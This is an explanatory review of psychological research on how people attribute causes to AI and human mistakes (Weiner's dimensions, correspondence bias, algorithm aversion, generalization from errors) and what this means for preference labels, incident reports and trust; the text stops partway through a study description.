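# How People Explain AI Mistakes, and What That Does to Feedback, Incident Reports and Trust

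## What are attribution biases, and where do human judgments of AI enter?

An attribution is a person's explanation of what caused an outcome or behavior, and an attribution bias is a systematic error in such explanations. Suppose a colleague and an AI assistant each prepare half of a quarterly report, and each reports an expense total of 4,310 as 4,130. The supervisor who finds both errors has to decide what caused each one. The colleague may have been tired, or may never have been good with figures. The assistant may have worked from a garbled table, or may get sums of this kind wrong every time. If the supervisor rechecks one column for the colleague but stops using the assistant altogether, the difference comes from beliefs about what caused the errors, since the errors themselves are identical.

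### How people explain a mistake

The study of such beliefs goes back to the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider, whose 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* treated ordinary people as amateur psychologists with a working theory of why others act as they do. Heider called this theory "naive psychology". Later researchers built much of the field on one of its basic distinctions, between causes within the person and causes in the environment. Some think they relied on it too heavily. *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, by Reisenzein and Rudolph, recounts the psychologist Bertram Malle's objection that Heider cared more about the distinction between intentional actions and unintentional behavior. This objection matters little for an arithmetic slip, which nobody intends, but it matters more when a chatbot makes a false statement and the user has to decide whether to think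 of it as an error or a lie.

The social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people find causes by comparing cases, somewhat as an experimenter would. They consider whether other people respond to the same thing in the same way (consensus), whether the person responds this way only to this thing (distinctiveness), and whether the person responds this way every time (consistency). If the rest of the staff add the column correctly, but the colleague also gets other columns wrong and got this one wrong last quarter, the cause seems to lie in the colleague. If everyone gets this column wrong every quarter and the colleague adds all the others correctly, the cause is more likely to lie in the column.

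McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested Kelley's model on Yale undergraduates. Sixty-four of them read 16 short statements about other people (one was "George translates the sentence incorrectly"), each with high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, and chose the most probable cause. All three kinds of information affected which causes the students chose and how far they expected the behavior to extend to other situations. But the questionnaire included this information, and McArthur noted that it could not show whether people would look for it unprompted. A supervisor who has seen a single error usually has none of this information. With an AI assistant, the supervisor could get some of it in a minute by submitting the same column again, but might not bother.

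The version of the theory most relevant to AI errors is Weiner's (1985) *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, which identifies three properties that different causes share.

Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the actor. The colleague being bad with numbers is an internal cause, while a smudged invoice is an external one. For the assistant, an internal cause would be something in how the model processes digits, and an external one might be an unclear instruction from the supervisor.

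Stability is how long people expect a cause to last, which affects how likely they think the outcome is to recur. Poor aptitude, for example, is a lasting cause of failure, while a bad night's sleep is a temporary one. In AI, the clearest lasting cause is a fault that produces the same error whenever the same kind of input comes up. Causes can also be temporary, because language model output usually involves some random sampling, so a second attempt at the same task may come out right.

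Controllability is how much the observer thinks the actor could have changed the outcome. The colleague could have checked the sum, but it is harder to say whether the assistant could have. An observer may well ask instead whether the developer who trained the assistant, or the supervisor who did not check its work, could have prevented the mistake.

These are properties of causes as an observer sees them, so people can classify the same cause differently. Weiner's early scheme listed ability as stable, but Weiner later conceded that it looks unstable to anyone who thinks the person can learn. Similarly, an AI's weakness at arithmetic will seem temporary to a user who expects the system to improve and permanent to one who thinks of it as finished software. Both views turn up among chatbot users. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) sorted users' comments on several kinds of chatbot error, and a belief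 that the AI can improve over time appeared in about 10% of responses to factual errors and 14% of responses to hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact). About 12% of responses to biased answers blamed how the AI was coded, and about 12% of responses to factual errors pointed to the user's own input. The figures cover only chatbots, so they give an idea of the range of causes people cite but don't show how these explanations compare with those for a person's mistake.

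Weiner argued that people's expectations about what will happen next depend mainly on the stability of the perceived cause, rather than its locus. People expect more failures when they trace a failure to a lasting cause, but may expect something different when the cause seems temporary. Weiner drew on evidence from a wide range of settings. Customers who blamed a faulty product on a bad company expected further trouble and wanted their money back, while those who blamed a bad shipment were content with an exchange. People making parole decisions likewise saw a prisoner as a worse risk if the crime seemed to come from a psychopathic personality than if it seemed to come from temporary unemployment. Weiner acknowledged that no single laboratory study was definitive and based the case on the agreement among them. *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation*, a later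 review by Weiner, calls the findings "definitively replicable", though Weiner founded the theory under review.

### Correspondence bias

The best-known candidate for a mistake in how people explain behavior is correspondence bias, the tendency to read behavior as a sign of the actor's character or attitudes even when the situation explains it. Many authors call it the fundamental attribution error.

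The classic demonstration is an experiment by Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. They gave 51 Duke University students a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba that either defended or attacked Castro. They presented it as another student's answer to a political science exam. The exam question, printed with the essay, either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (extremely anti-Castro) to 70 (extremely pro-Castro).

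| How the writer came to the position | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Assigned by the instructor | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

When the instructor had assigned the side, the students should have inferred very little about the writer from the side the essay took. They allowed for the assignment, but only enough to close about half of the gap in their judgments. About half of the gap also remained in a second experiment, which presented the text as a debate speech.

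Jones and Harris considered two other explanations for the effect. The first, that students thought the writer had some choice, fits poorly with the second experiment, in which students who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. They thought it more likely that the text itself carried information, since someone who can produce pro-Castro arguments on demand may have some sympathy for them. In a third experiment, on racial segregation, the speakers had a list of ready-made arguments to draw on, and the effect remained. Jones and Harris concluded that observers do take the situation into account, but perhaps not as much as a rational analysis would require. According to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, a course page on the experiment, researchers replicated the effect for more than 30 years, mostly with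 American college students.

An AI system's output depends heavily on its situation, including the prompt, the files it received and the instructions of the company that deployed it. The person who reads the output may see none of these. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (2022) adapted the Jones and Harris design for 231 American adults, who watched a one-minute speech for or against legal medical marijuana by either a person or Pepper, a humanoid robot. Participants then rated what the speaker "truly believes" on a 7-point scale. Averaged over chosen and assigned positions, ratings for the two speeches differed by 1.6 points for the person and 3.2 points for the robot, so the inference from speech to attitude was about twice as strong for the robot. However, participants might have taken a robot's "true belief" to mean whatever its programmers put there, which would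 make their ratings fairly reasonable. A talking robot with arms and a face is also quite different from the plain text that people rate when they evaluate a language model.

In the quarterly report example, correspondence bias would lead the supervisor to conclude that the colleague is careless, or that the assistant cannot add, without asking whether both had copied from the same faulty invoice. This is strictly an error about locus, but people who make it also tend to judge the cause to be stable, because they generally think of traits as both internal and lasting.

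### Where judgments of AI have consequences

The supervisor's private opinion matters little until somebody records it or acts on it. People record or act on their judgments of AI mainly in the labels developers use for training, in incident reports, and in everyday decisions about whether to take a system's advice.

Chatbot developers ask people to compare outputs. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one, and this record is called a preference label. The developers use many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. For each pair, training adjusts the reward model to score the preferred answer higher than the other. The adjustment is small if the scores already agree with the label by a wide margin, and large if they strongly disagree with it. After enough pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater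 has seen, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A preference label records a choice without the reason for it. If a rater rejects an answer because one small slip made the rest seem unreliable, the reward model gets the same signal as if the whole answer had been bad. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from the point that raters evaluate what they believe the AI did. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it was holding the ball and so rewarded the wrong behavior. These evaluators misjudged what had happened, whereas an attribution bias is a mistake about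 why something happened. It is less clear that mistakes about causes affect the labels, because raters often compare two AI answers, and a general distrust of AI would count equally against both.

An incident report describes a harm or near miss involving an AI system so that others can learn from it. Users' beliefs about the cause can affect whether they file a report at all, since someone who takes an error for a passing glitch has little reason to spend an hour describing it. Those beliefs also affect what users write, and therefore where readers look for the fault. Readers will look in the model if the report says "the assistant cannot add", but in the data if it says "the assistant received a corrupted table". Anyone who later counts causes across hundreds of reports is relying on the explanations of the people who filed them.

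The usual ideal for relying on advice is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. People can trust a system too little or too much. Algorithm aversion is relying on an algorithm less than on a person who performs no better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes it as losing confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after identical mistakes. Algorithm appreciation is giving advice more weight when it supposedly comes from an algorithm rather than a person. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) associates it particularly with analytical and predictive tasks, where machines seem more objective or consistent.

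The same person could show both, and one possible explanation is the perfect automation schema, the expectation that machines perform without error, which makes any error a surprise. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues describe it as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* (Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first questionnaire for it and called the second component all-or-none thinking. A supervisor who thinks this way would accept the assistant's sums unchecked until the first wrong one, and then accept none. Gibson and colleagues found fault with the earlier questionnaire's internal consistency. Their replacement was more consistent but predicted trust about as well as the old one.

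### From an error to a label, a report or a decision

Weiner's theory suggests the same causal sequence in feedback, incident reports and trust. Someone sees an error, infers its cause, predicts from that cause whether the error will recur, and then decides how to label the output, what to report or how much to rely on the system. If people see an AI's errors as fixed faults more readily than they do a person's, that difference should affect their predictions and, in turn, their labels, reports and reliance.

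This is a hypothesis, and any step in it could be wrong. The supervisor might be right that the assistant's slip reflects a fixed fault, in which case treating the assistant more harshly than the colleague is not a bias. A researcher needs to know how often the error recurs to tell whether the harsher treatment is biased. The supervisor might also hold a false belief and never act on it, because checking a sum takes little effort. Or dislike of AI might lower a rating without any thought about causes. The forecast of whether the error will recur should matter most for reliance, where the decision concerns the next column. A rater who compares two finished answers doesn't need to forecast anything, so a bias about recurrence could affect the rating only indirectly, for instance by changing how the rater reads the rest of an answer.

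Experimenters can test the effect of a source label, which tells people who or what produced an output, by changing the label while holding the output constant. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026) used a similar design in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*. Each of 27 programming students had one text session with a supposedly human tutor and one with a supposed AI, but the same human tutor wrote the feedback in both. The students often doubted that the AI could care about them, but reported few consistent differences in how useful the feedback was. A study this small could easily miss a moderate effect, and it examined tutoring rather than error. Still, it is a reason to expect that a source label will affect some judgments but not others.

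It also matters whether a study measures how much people blame someone for an error or whether they expect it to recur. Blame depends largely on whether the cause was controllable, while the expectation depends on whether the cause is stable. A colleague who skipped the check out of laziness one Friday deserves some blame but may do better on Monday, whereas one with a lifelong difficulty with numbers deserves none and will probably make the mistake again. In *Robots or frontline employees?*, Belanche, Casaló and colleagues (2020) gave American respondents imagined hotel and restaurant scenarios. Respondents held robots less responsible than human staff for the service but expected the robots' performance to be more stable. A survey that measured only how much people blame an AI could therefore find leniency even among those who have stopped using it.

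## Do people expect an AI's mistake to recur more than a person's?

People probably do expect an AI's mistake to recur more than a person's, but the difference looks moderate and few studies have measured it directly. The best evidence comes from Belanche and colleagues, who asked people to imagine hotel and restaurant visits and rate how likely the same kind of service was to happen again. Research on forecasting algorithms and chatbots covers related beliefs, such as whether an algorithm can learn from its mistakes.

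### Robots at the front desk

Belanche and colleagues expected people to see a robot's failures as more lasting than an employee's. They cited an earlier study by Casado and Más in which airline passengers saw a mechanical problem as a more permanent cause of delay than a mistake by staff. They also reasoned that a robot's behavior is largely fixed by its design and programming before any customer meets it, while an employee's effort and mood can change from one guest to the next.

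In the first experiment, 331 American respondents each read one of four versions of a story, assigned at random. The reader arrives at a hotel on an important business trip and checks in at the front desk with either an employee or a robot. A picture showed the employee or Pepper, the humanoid robot from the marijuana speeches. In the successful versions, check-in is quick and the room is the right one. In the failed versions, the receptionist is slow to notice the guest and verify the booking, then hands over a card that does not open the door, and another guest is already in the room.

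Respondents then rated two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was "It is likely that a similar situation could occur again at this hotel", and the other was about experiencing this type of service there in the future. The average of the two ratings was the measure of stability. The second experiment used the same statements about a restaurant.

| Scenario | Who provided the service | Average stability rating | Standard deviation |
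|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, success | Employee | 6.38 | 1.11 |
| Hotel, success | Robot | 6.38 | 1.12 |
| Hotel, failure | Employee | 5.68 | 1.21 |
| Hotel, failure | Robot | 6.21 | 1.12 |
| Restaurant, failure | Waiter | 5.43 | 1.10 |
| Restaurant, failure | Robot that can learn | 5.94 | 1.02 |
| Restaurant, failure | Robot with fixed scripts | 6.25 | 0.93 |

After a successful check-in, the ratings for the robot and the employee were identical. After a failure, respondents who had read about the robot rated a repeat 0.53 points more likely than those who had read about the employee. That is a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around the average), so the two groups' answers overlapped a great deal.

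The restaurant experiment had 229 respondents and used only failures. The waiter ignores the diners at first, recommends a German Riesling when they ask about Italian wines, forgets one burger and mixes up the other two meals. Respondents in the robot groups also read about a newspaper interview in which the manager explained the technology. One group read that the robot followed fixed scripts and repeated its actions mechanically, and the other that it analyzed its encounters with customers and could adapt over time. Respondents took in these descriptions, rating the scripted robot 1.61 on average and the learning robot 3.88 on a 5-point scale from basic and repetitive to sophisticated and adaptive.

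The scripted robot's high stability rating means little, because respondents had just read that it repeats its actions. The learning robot is a better test, because its description gave people an explicit reason to expect improvement and the waiter's story did not. Respondents still thought the learning robot was more likely than the waiter to repeat its mistake, by 0.51 points. The gap was almost the same in the hotel story, which did not describe the robot's technology. The description of learning may have made people expect a repeat slightly less, since the learning robot's rating was 0.31 points below the scripted robot's, but that difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

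### What the ratings leave open

The statements are about the hotel or restaurant rather than the robot or employee. This matters because, as Belanche and colleagues point out, customers in such places typically deal with different staff on each visit. A guest may think a careless receptionist will be just as careless tomorrow but expect somebody else to be at the desk, whereas the robot will presumably still be there. Similarly, a supervisor might think an arithmetic error is less likely to recur "in this department" because another colleague will prepare the next report.

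This explanation also fits the hotel results. Ratings of how lasting the robot's performance seemed barely moved, from 6.38 after a success to 6.21 after a failure, while ratings for the employee fell from 6.38 to 5.68. Belanche and colleagues had argued that a robot's failure would seem more lasting than its success, because it would confirm customers' doubts about robots, and that ratings for employees would be much the same either way. The gap between robot and employee after a failure therefore seems to come mainly from leniency toward the employee, and less from harshness toward the robot.

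Guests who assume that most check-ins go well, and that a different person will be on duty next time, would expect another good check-in after a good one, but not another bad one after a bad one. Belanche and colleagues' reading is closer to a second explanation, that people think employees learn from their failures, which would produce the same answers. Asking about "this receptionist" and "this robot" would have helped to separate the two explanations.

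The averages are also close to the top of the scale. After a success, both were 6.38 out of 7, so respondents who felt surer about the robot had little room to show it. The difference after failures is therefore better established than the lack of a difference after successes. The paper's summary, that customers expect employees to "shape up", also seems too strong. The average for the employee's failure was well above the scale's midpoint of 4, so respondents generally agreed that it could happen again, though less strongly than they did for the robot.

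The statements also don't distinguish a fixed fault from a general tendency to make mistakes. Suppose one supervisor believes the AI assistant will swap two digits every time it reads a certain invoice, and another believes it makes an unpredictable slip in about one column out of twenty. Both would agree that a similar error is likely to occur again, but only the first believes in a fixed fault. The first supervisor could keep that invoice away from the assistant and trust it with the rest, whereas the second would have to check everything.

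The scenarios were also imaginary, though people in the pretests found them fairly realistic, rating the hotel failure 5.33 out of 7 on average and the restaurant failure 4.59. Most respondents had probably never met a robot receptionist, so they had to answer from a general idea of what robots are like. Someone who uses a language model every day can draw on experience of its mistakes. That experience might weaken the expectation that mistakes will recur, or strengthen it if the same errors keep coming back.

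Later studies of robot failures have not always measured stability. *Users taking the blame?* omits it on the grounds that earlier work had found it less relevant in failures. One of the two works it cites for this is a meta-analysis of how attributions relate to customer outcomes. But stability could differ between robots and people even if it mattered little for those outcomes. In the hotel experiment, it differed between them only in failures.

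### The belief that algorithms cannot learn

People might expect a machine's mistake to recur because they think machines cannot learn from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, concluded from seven preregistered studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from their mistakes. They found this pattern across several kinds of prediction and call the assumption "often faulty", although how faulty it is depends on the system.

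They support this explanation with mediation and moderation evidence. A mediation analysis measures the belief along with the choice. Participants see an adviser described as either an algorithm or a person, then rate how well it can learn from mistakes. If people avoid the algorithm more than the person, and much of that difference disappears once the analysis adjusts for these ratings, the belief is a plausible reason for the avoidance. However, the experimenter changes the adviser but only measures the belief, so a general dislike of algorithms could cause both the avoidance and the low ratings.

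Moderation evidence helps with this problem because researchers change something that should make the belief matter less, then see whether people avoid algorithms less. Reich and colleagues highlighted an algorithm's ability to learn and report that this reduced algorithm aversion. A general dislike of algorithms would not obviously respond to information about learning. In the five studies in *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), participants also used algorithms more when they were labeled "learning". But the label told people that the algorithm's predictions become more precise over time, so some may have chosen it because they expected better accuracy, not because they had been worried about repeated mistakes.

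Believing that an AI can learn from a mistake is also different from expecting it to stop making that mistake soon. One supervisor may think the assistant cannot learn from a correction but still regard the swapped digits as a chance slip, unlikely to happen again soon. Another may expect the developer to fix the fault in next month's update but expect to see it every day until then. The second supervisor has more reason to avoid the system this week, despite believing it will improve. For a person, the two judgments usually go together, because the colleague who made the error also hears about it and can be more careful next time. With software, the correction has to reach the developer, or at least stay in the conversation, before it can change anything.

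So the work of Reich and colleagues gives a good reason why people might expect an AI's mistakes to recur, but it is less direct evidence that people do expect this. The belief does appear in other research. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) compares reactions to AI and human errors in four experiments. It links the spread of distrust from one AI system to others with a view of AI as inflexible and unable to learn.

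### From what a robot says to what it believes

Before people can think of an error as a fixed fault in the machine, they have to decide that the machine caused it. Correspondence bias could make them decide this too quickly. The stronger bias toward the robot in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* came mainly from one of the two speeches on medical marijuana, as the averages show. They are on a scale from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it).

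| Speech | Attitude attributed to the person | Attitude attributed to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| For legalization | 5.52 | 5.78 |
| Against legalization | 3.89 | 2.56 |

Participants who heard the speech for legalization attributed similar attitudes to the person and the robot. Those who heard the speech against it placed the person near the middle of the scale but thought the robot really opposed legalization. The speech they heard accounted for 23% of the variation in the attitudes they attributed to the person and 58% for the robot. Participants were also more confident in their judgments of the robot.

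Whether the speaker had chosen or been assigned the position did not significantly affect how strongly participants inferred an attitude from the speech, although it did in the experiment by Jones and Harris. But this study divided 231 people among eight versions of the video, so it could have missed a small effect. The assignment did affect participants' general impression of the robot, which was better when the robot had been assigned the unpopular speech than when it had supposedly chosen to give it. Participants showed no such tendency with the person.

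The difference between the two speakers may come from what listeners already assume about people's views. The researchers cite a survey in which 91% of Americans wanted medical marijuana to be legal. When a person argues against it, listeners can reasonably suspect that the speaker privately agrees with the majority, especially if someone else chose the topic and the side. Listeners have no similar expectation about a robot's views, so they have only the speech to go on. This would lead them to draw stronger conclusions about the robot than about the person after the unpopular speech, and similar conclusions about both after the popular one, as they did. They could do this without believing that robots have a more fixed character than people. The experiment did not test this explanation, but one way to do so would be to use a topic on which opinion is evenly split.

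Even if the bias is real, the experiment does not measure beliefs about error. A speech for or against marijuana is not a mistake, and the researchers asked what the speaker believed, not what it would do next. A participant could be certain that the robot opposes legalization and equally certain that a programmer could quickly reverse its opinion. In Weiner's terms, the study measures locus rather than stability. Similarly, the supervisor can decide that the swapped digits came from the assistant and not the invoice without deciding whether the assistant will swap them again.

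### Chatbots and language models

Research on chatbots adds some evidence about everyday use, but it doesn't compare a machine's mistake with a person's as directly. *Who's Sorry Now* comes close to measuring stability. Its 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made one of three errors. It got a reservation time wrong because of a time zone, invented a citation, or suggested nursing and teaching to a girl who had said she liked problem-solving. Participants then rated whether they would trust the chatbot to answer correctly the next time they used it.

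Participants were more willing to do so after the wrong time than after the invented citation or the biased advice. But how angry they said they would be, and how inclined to stop using the chatbot, did not differ significantly across the three errors. This fits Weiner's view that expectations about the future depend on something other than how bad the failure felt. It also suggests that people think some AI errors are more likely to recur than others. They may see a muddled time zone as a slip but an invented source as something the chatbot is prone to do.

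However, the ratings may reflect explanations given in the study as much as any beliefs participants brought with them. Every participant saw several apologies for each error, including one that explained the cause. The chatbot explained the wrong time as a failure to account for the time zone on that occasion. It blamed the biased advice on biases in its training data, and the invented citation on the fact that it generates text from patterns without checking it. The last two causes are lasting, and people trusted the chatbot less after those two errors. The study also didn't ask anyone to rate a human assistant who had made the same mistakes, so it doesn't show whether people would have been more forgiving of a person.

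The tutoring experiment by Vu and colleagues included a human comparison. Students reported five tutor mistakes in the supposedly human sessions and five in the supposedly AI sessions. A mistake lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually explained it away or played it down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. Their reactions did not differ consistently between the two types of session.

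Two of the students did explain a mistake by what they thought the tutor was. After the "AI" tutor accepted a wrong answer from one of them as correct, the student said that the mistake was "expected" and that the tutor "forgot" the right answer. "Expected" suggests a lasting weakness but "forgot" suggests a momentary lapse, so a casual remark like this may not reflect a settled theory. Ten instances are far too few to rule out a difference as large as the one in the hotel experiment. Still, these students were dealing with mistakes in their own lessons, and most did not seem to conclude much about the tutor's nature from them.

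People can expect AI to make frequent mistakes without expecting any particular one to recur, so surveys of how often AI makes mistakes don't show whether people expect recurrence. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes sometimes, often or very often, and only 2% said it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers. The survey question did not cover people's mistakes, so the answers don't allow a comparison with AI's. They do suggest that few people start out believing that generative AI is perfect, so an error may surprise them less than the perfect automation schema would predict.

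A good test of correspondence bias in how people judge a language model would show them an answer, tell some of them that the operator had instructed the model to take that position, and ask what the model tends to say without that instruction. *Neural Transparency* (2025) studied a related judgment in the opposite direction. Participants wrote the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's replies) for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted how strongly it would show various traits. The researchers compared these predictions with activity inside the model that corresponds to each trait.

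For empathy, the predictions matched the measurements fairly well, with a correlation of 0.68. But participants tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones, even though they had written the instructions themselves. This makes correspondence bias harder to avoid, because allowing for the situation requires some idea of how much it changes behavior. A person who knows that a chatbot had a prompt might still blame the model for something the prompt caused, or blame the prompt for something the model does anyway.

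None of these studies measured the beliefs of the paid raters who supply preference labels, or of professionals who supervise AI systems at work. The participants were students and members of the public, many of them recruited online and answering as customers or ordinary users. In a short conference paper, *When AI Gets It Wrong*, Ur Rehman and Chen (2025) set out to study a more relevant group, employees. They ask how attribution affects whether employees contest an AI's output, and also consider how easy it is to do so and whether employees feel safe doing it. But whether employees contest an error may not reveal whether they expect it to recur. An employee could be sure that the system will repeat its mistake and keep quiet because complaining takes too long.

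Results from hotel guests may not carry over to raters unchanged. A guest judges the robot after one bad check-in, while a rater may read hundreds of answers and could notice that a model gets the same kind of sum wrong every time, which is what Kelley calls consistency. But raters may also see a different prompt on every screen without knowing which model wrote which answer. They could then have little idea whether a particular mistake would recur, even after reading AI output all day.

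## How far do people generalize from one AI mistake?

A supervisor who expects the assistant to swap digits again may also stop trusting it with other tasks, such as writing the report's summary, or stop trusting AI systems in general, including a similar assistant from another company. Experiments fairly consistently find that people generalize more from one AI system to another than from one person to another. The evidence about generalizing across tasks is more mixed. Some of it doesn't compare AI with people, and a mistake can change what people believe about a system without much changing what they will pay to use it.

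### From one topic to another

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 American crowd workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers picked language models that were about as accurate in each topic as the people they were compared with, so any difference between estimates for AI and for people should mostly reflect different beliefs about the two.

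Kelly and colleagues inferred those beliefs using item response theory, a method from educational testing that explains scores by the test-taker's ability and the questions' difficulty. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty. On the usual scale, someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 27% chance with a question of difficulty 2. Ability and difficulty can't be observed directly, so researchers estimate them by finding the values that best fit many scores. Kelly and colleagues applied the method to the workers' guesses about the other player's scores to estimate how much ability the workers attributed to that player. They used one version of the model with a single general ability and another with a separate ability for each topic.

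The version with separate abilities predicted the workers' guesses better for both AI and people, so the workers did not treat AI as equally good at everything. But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the true correlations were similar. Feedback did not remove this difference. After seeing a first round of scores from the less accurate AI systems, the workers lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four topics, even though they had initially underestimated the systems at math and video games.

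This is good evidence that people generalize more broadly across an AI's abilities, but it doesn't show that they are harsher on AI. If the workers expected its abilities to be correlated, a good score in one topic should also have raised their estimates for the others. The experiment also doesn't show how people react to a single mistake, because the feedback was a score out of 12. It ran in January 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots.

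*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people generalize from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that were more likely to change participants' estimates, and collected 18,972 responses in total.

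They then trained a small language model to predict when people would revise their estimates. Its average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. These figures may be too high for everyday use, because the training data included extra pairs of questions chosen to change people's minds. The chance of a revision also depended on the content of the questions. A wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change expectations about a question on metabolism, while a right answer about a sitcom had little effect on expectations about arithmetic. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about color was unlikely to change expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

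These results can be reconciled with those of Kelly and colleagues, because a score on 12 questions is much stronger evidence of ability than one answer. Participants could believe that an AI that is good at one task tends to be good at others, and still think one answer too weak a reason to change their minds. Vafa and colleagues did not ask about answers given by humans, so their results don't show whether people would generalize less from a human mistake. The study suggests that swapped digits would make the supervisor doubt the assistant's other sums more than its prose.

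People can also generalize too much from correct answers. Vafa and colleagues predicted where people would expect eight language models to succeed, then tested whether the models did. Of the eight, GPT-4 matched expectations best when users needed to be only 50% sure of an answer before relying on the model, and worst when they needed to be 99% sure, though all eight scored within about 0.01 of each other at the 99% threshold. A capable model's good answers may lead people to trust it with questions it gets wrong.

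### Mistakes that look silly

Some mistakes look worse than others, possibly because people judge AI by what humans find difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). Suppose the supervisor thinks a new colleague is equally likely to be good or poor at arithmetic. A good colleague gets 1% of easy sums and 40% of hard sums wrong, while a poor one gets 20% and 80% wrong. The chance that the colleague is good falls from 50% to 33% after a mistake on a hard sum, but to about 5% after a mistake on an easy one.

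This reasoning works for people because sums that are hard for one person are usually hard for others. But an AI's errors may not depend on how hard people find the sums. Suppose a good assistant gets 20% of sums wrong and a poor one gets 60% wrong, whether the sums are easy or hard for people. Any mistake then lowers the chance that the assistant is good from 50% to 25%, so the supervisor should not worry more about a mistake on an easy sum than about one on a hard sum.

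Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with math problems from an international school test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem, saw its answer to another problem, and then estimated the chance again. A separate group did the same for a randomly chosen person.

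Failing an easy problem counted against both ChatGPT and the person more than failing a hard one. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points for ChatGPT and 11 for the person, although only 114 participants saw the person fail. People therefore seem to generalize from an AI's mistakes on easy problems much as they do from a person's, and perhaps less strongly. If this is a bias, it comes from treating the AI too much like a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar tendency when people predicted the decisions GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

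Projection can also make people rely on AI too much. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a math problem to an AI or a person, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. In the end, 34% of participants gave the AI both kinds of problem when it had a name and a humanlike style, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Some participants had apparently concluded from the AI's success on hard problems that it must be better at easy ones too.

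The most realistic test involved Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. Current and expecting parents saw real conversations in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or on brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but the first is closer to something a person might say. The researchers compared answers that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. The less reasonable answers lowered trust by about 75% more than the more reasonable ones. Parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable answers and 49% of those who had seen the more reasonable ones.

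This result is closer to the work of people who rate language models because it concerns real chatbot answers. But the parents judged the chatbot as a whole rather than choosing the better of two answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a silly mistake would also affect preference labels.

### Why beliefs and bids may differ

Easy mistakes can also lower people's opinion of a system just because they are easier to notice. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) showed participants 30 sentences from product descriptions, each labeled as describing a laptop or a jacket. Participants said whether they agreed with each label and later estimated how many were right. In three of the groups, 22 of the 30 labels (73%) were right, but the eight errors were on different kinds of sentence in each group.

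| Where the errors fell | Labels participants agreed with | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| Sentences nobody could classify reliably | 86% | 78% |

Participants who saw errors on easy sentences gave the lowest estimate, but it was close to the share of labels they had agreed with. They seem to have roughly counted the errors they saw, without lowering their estimate further because the errors were obvious. Participants in the other groups accepted many wrong labels because they could not tell the labels were wrong. Participants also did not know whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels, so the study is more about noticing errors than about beliefs about AI.

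In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) made an AI tool's errors easy to see and measured whether people would pay to use it. The 577 American participants watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants guessed the result each time and then saw a summary that included the error rate.

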